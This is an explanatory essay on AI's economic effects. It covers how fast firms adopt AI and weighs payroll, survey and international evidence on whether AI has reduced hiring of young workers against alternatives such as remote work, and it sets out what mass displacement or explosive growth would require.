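Narayanan and Kapoor think the economic effects will take decades, even if AI improves quickly. They compare AI to electricity. Factory owners who replaced their steam engines with electric motors gained little at first and took decades to redesign their factories around the new technology. Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms to take just as long to reorganize around AI, particularly where mistakes are dangerous. They also expect people to spend more time telling AI what to do and checking the results.

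The electricity comparison works best while AI is a tool. Factories had to change their layouts to benefit from electric motors, but a firm doesn't have to redesign itself to hire a competent remote worker. If human-level AI could join a firm in the same way, ask questions and learn the job, adoption could be as quick as hiring. Current systems don't learn well enough for this, so the comparison seems reasonable for now.

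The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment* reports that 3.7 per cent did in September 2023. The Bureau has since broadened its question, so that figure isn't strictly comparable with later ones. Figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026, show a rise from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. At that rate of 6 percentage points a year, the share would take nearly ten years to reach 80 per cent, although technologies often spread faster once well established.

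These figures are a poor measure of how much work AI does. A firm that uses a chatbot for occasional emails counts the same as one that has automated its whole customer service department. Small firms also count as much as large ones, even though a few large employers could displace far more workers.

### Young workers

The best-known evidence of displacement comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month at a fixed set of firms, up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks language models could help with or take over.

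They found no sign of widespread job losses. Since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, employment had grown by about 6 per cent overall and by 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among people aged 22 to 25, it had fallen by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and risen by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment of young people in the more exposed jobs was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones (0.89/1.10 is about 0.81). Older workers had no comparable gap.

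The gap came from reduced hiring, not dismissals. It was concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, with no similar decline where they mainly use it to help them work. This is roughly what the task model predicts if beginners do the simple, well-documented tasks and experienced workers rely on judgement learned on the job.

But Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap, and some of their own checks weaken the case. During the pandemic, before ChatGPT, young workers did unusually well in the most exposed occupations compared with less exposed ones, then fell back. These occupations had returned roughly to their earlier position by November 2022, so the end of that boom doesn't fully explain the later decline, but the episode shows that something other than AI can drive more and less exposed occupations apart. Young people's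 employment fell by 18 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth, but by only 9 points when the researchers compared occupations with similar shares of college graduates. The estimate may be smaller in that comparison because something else hurt educated young workers, or because AI is best at the work people learn to do in college.

The payroll sample also contains too many large firms. A national survey found a gap of 2 points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 in the payroll data, and the 2-point gap was within the survey's margin of error.

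Another Census source at least partly supports them. Tucker's *You're (not) Hired* uses administrative records and finds that employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 per cent in the most exposed combinations of state and industry over the ten quarters after ChatGPT appeared. But hiring fell immediately, when hardly any firms said they used AI. Some employers may have held back in anticipation, but the timing also suggests another cause.

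Remote work is the main alternative to AI as an explanation for why young graduates are struggling to find jobs. Managers find it harder to train beginners they rarely meet, so firms whose staff work from home may prefer experienced people. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming points out that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT appeared. The Daily Upside's *Don’t blame AI for youth unemployment* reports a calculation by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that remote work explains 64 per cent of the rise in unemployment among young graduates since the pandemic. Their unemployment rate rose from 3.1 to 3.7 per cent, so remote work would account for about 0.4 percentage points.

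Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that young people also lost ground in exposed jobs that nobody can do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. Allowing for remote work reduced their estimate only from 18 points to 15. Lambert and Schindler, who used online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work explained much more. The findings probably differ because of the data, and neither study's data cover the whole labour market.

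Iscenko and Millet (2026) reject the AI explanation. Another possible explanation is interest rates, which began to rise a few months before ChatGPT was released. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that controlling for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates made almost no difference to their results. Conversable Economist's *The job market for recent college graduates* (2026) adds that these graduates missed part of their education in the pandemic, and that several explanations could be true at once. Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI.

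*Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) reports that Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant increase in unemployment among recent American graduates relative to others. This doesn't necessarily contradict the payroll study. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a café isn't unemployed, but is missing from the payroll of an exposed occupation. A small effect may also fail to reach statistical significance.

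Evidence from other countries is mixed as well. Rost and Stephany mention a study of 110 economies in which job advertisements fell in occupations exposed to AI after ChatGPT appeared, but not significantly more for junior jobs than for senior jobs. In the summer of 2026, they surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms about how AI would affect hiring over the next two years. About 31 per cent expected to hire fewer beginners and under 6 per cent expected to hire more. For experienced staff, the shares were 25 and 10 per cent. Most expected no change in either group.

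The survey also included an experiment in which managers read a description of extra work that was either standardised or required judgement. Those who read about work requiring judgement were less willing, by about half a point on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring a beginner. This supports the task model, since the job was entry-level in both cases and only the tasks differed.

Managers may not do what they say they would. Firms with falling revenue were more likely to expect AI to reduce their hiring of beginners (42 per cent, compared with 29 per cent of firms with neither steady growth nor steady decline). Struggling firms may have more reason to automate, or their managers may be blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

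AI has probably made it somewhat harder for young people to enter some occupations, but nobody has convincingly separated its effect from the effects of remote work and the aftermath of the pandemic. Early figures could also exaggerate the lasting damage if job losses show up before job creation, as the subtitle of *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) says.

### What each economic claim requires

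AI can seriously disrupt particular occupations without reaching human level or causing explosive growth. A system that processes invoices cheaply can displace clerks, and companies that stop hiring junior programmers can close off the usual way into the profession. Labour's share of income can also fall by several percentage points this way, as it has before.

AI could displace workers across nearly all office work only if it reached human level and cost less than human wages, and if firms were willing to use it. This doesn't require fast economic growth. Slow growth would make the job losses more painful, because these workers would find fewer new jobs and governments would have less extra revenue to help them.

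Human-level AI as defined here would not be enough to make human labour lose almost all its value. Machines would also have to do physical work, and be cheap and plentiful. But they would not have to be better than people, and the change could take many decades.

Explosive growth matters most for promises of abundance. An economy that grows 30 per cent a year is almost 14 times as large after ten years, so a tax of just over 7 per cent would then raise as much as the whole economy produces today. If it grew 2 per cent a year, raising the same revenue would take a tax of 82 per cent. Anyone who expects AI to make everybody rich within a decade is therefore assuming something close to explosive growth.

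If two economies start out equal and one grows by 30 per cent a year while the other grows by 3 per cent, the first is about ten times as large after a decade. One country could therefore leave the others far behind economically without a singularity, but it would need machines that can replace people in nearly every essential task, and enough energy, materials and factories to keep building more of them.
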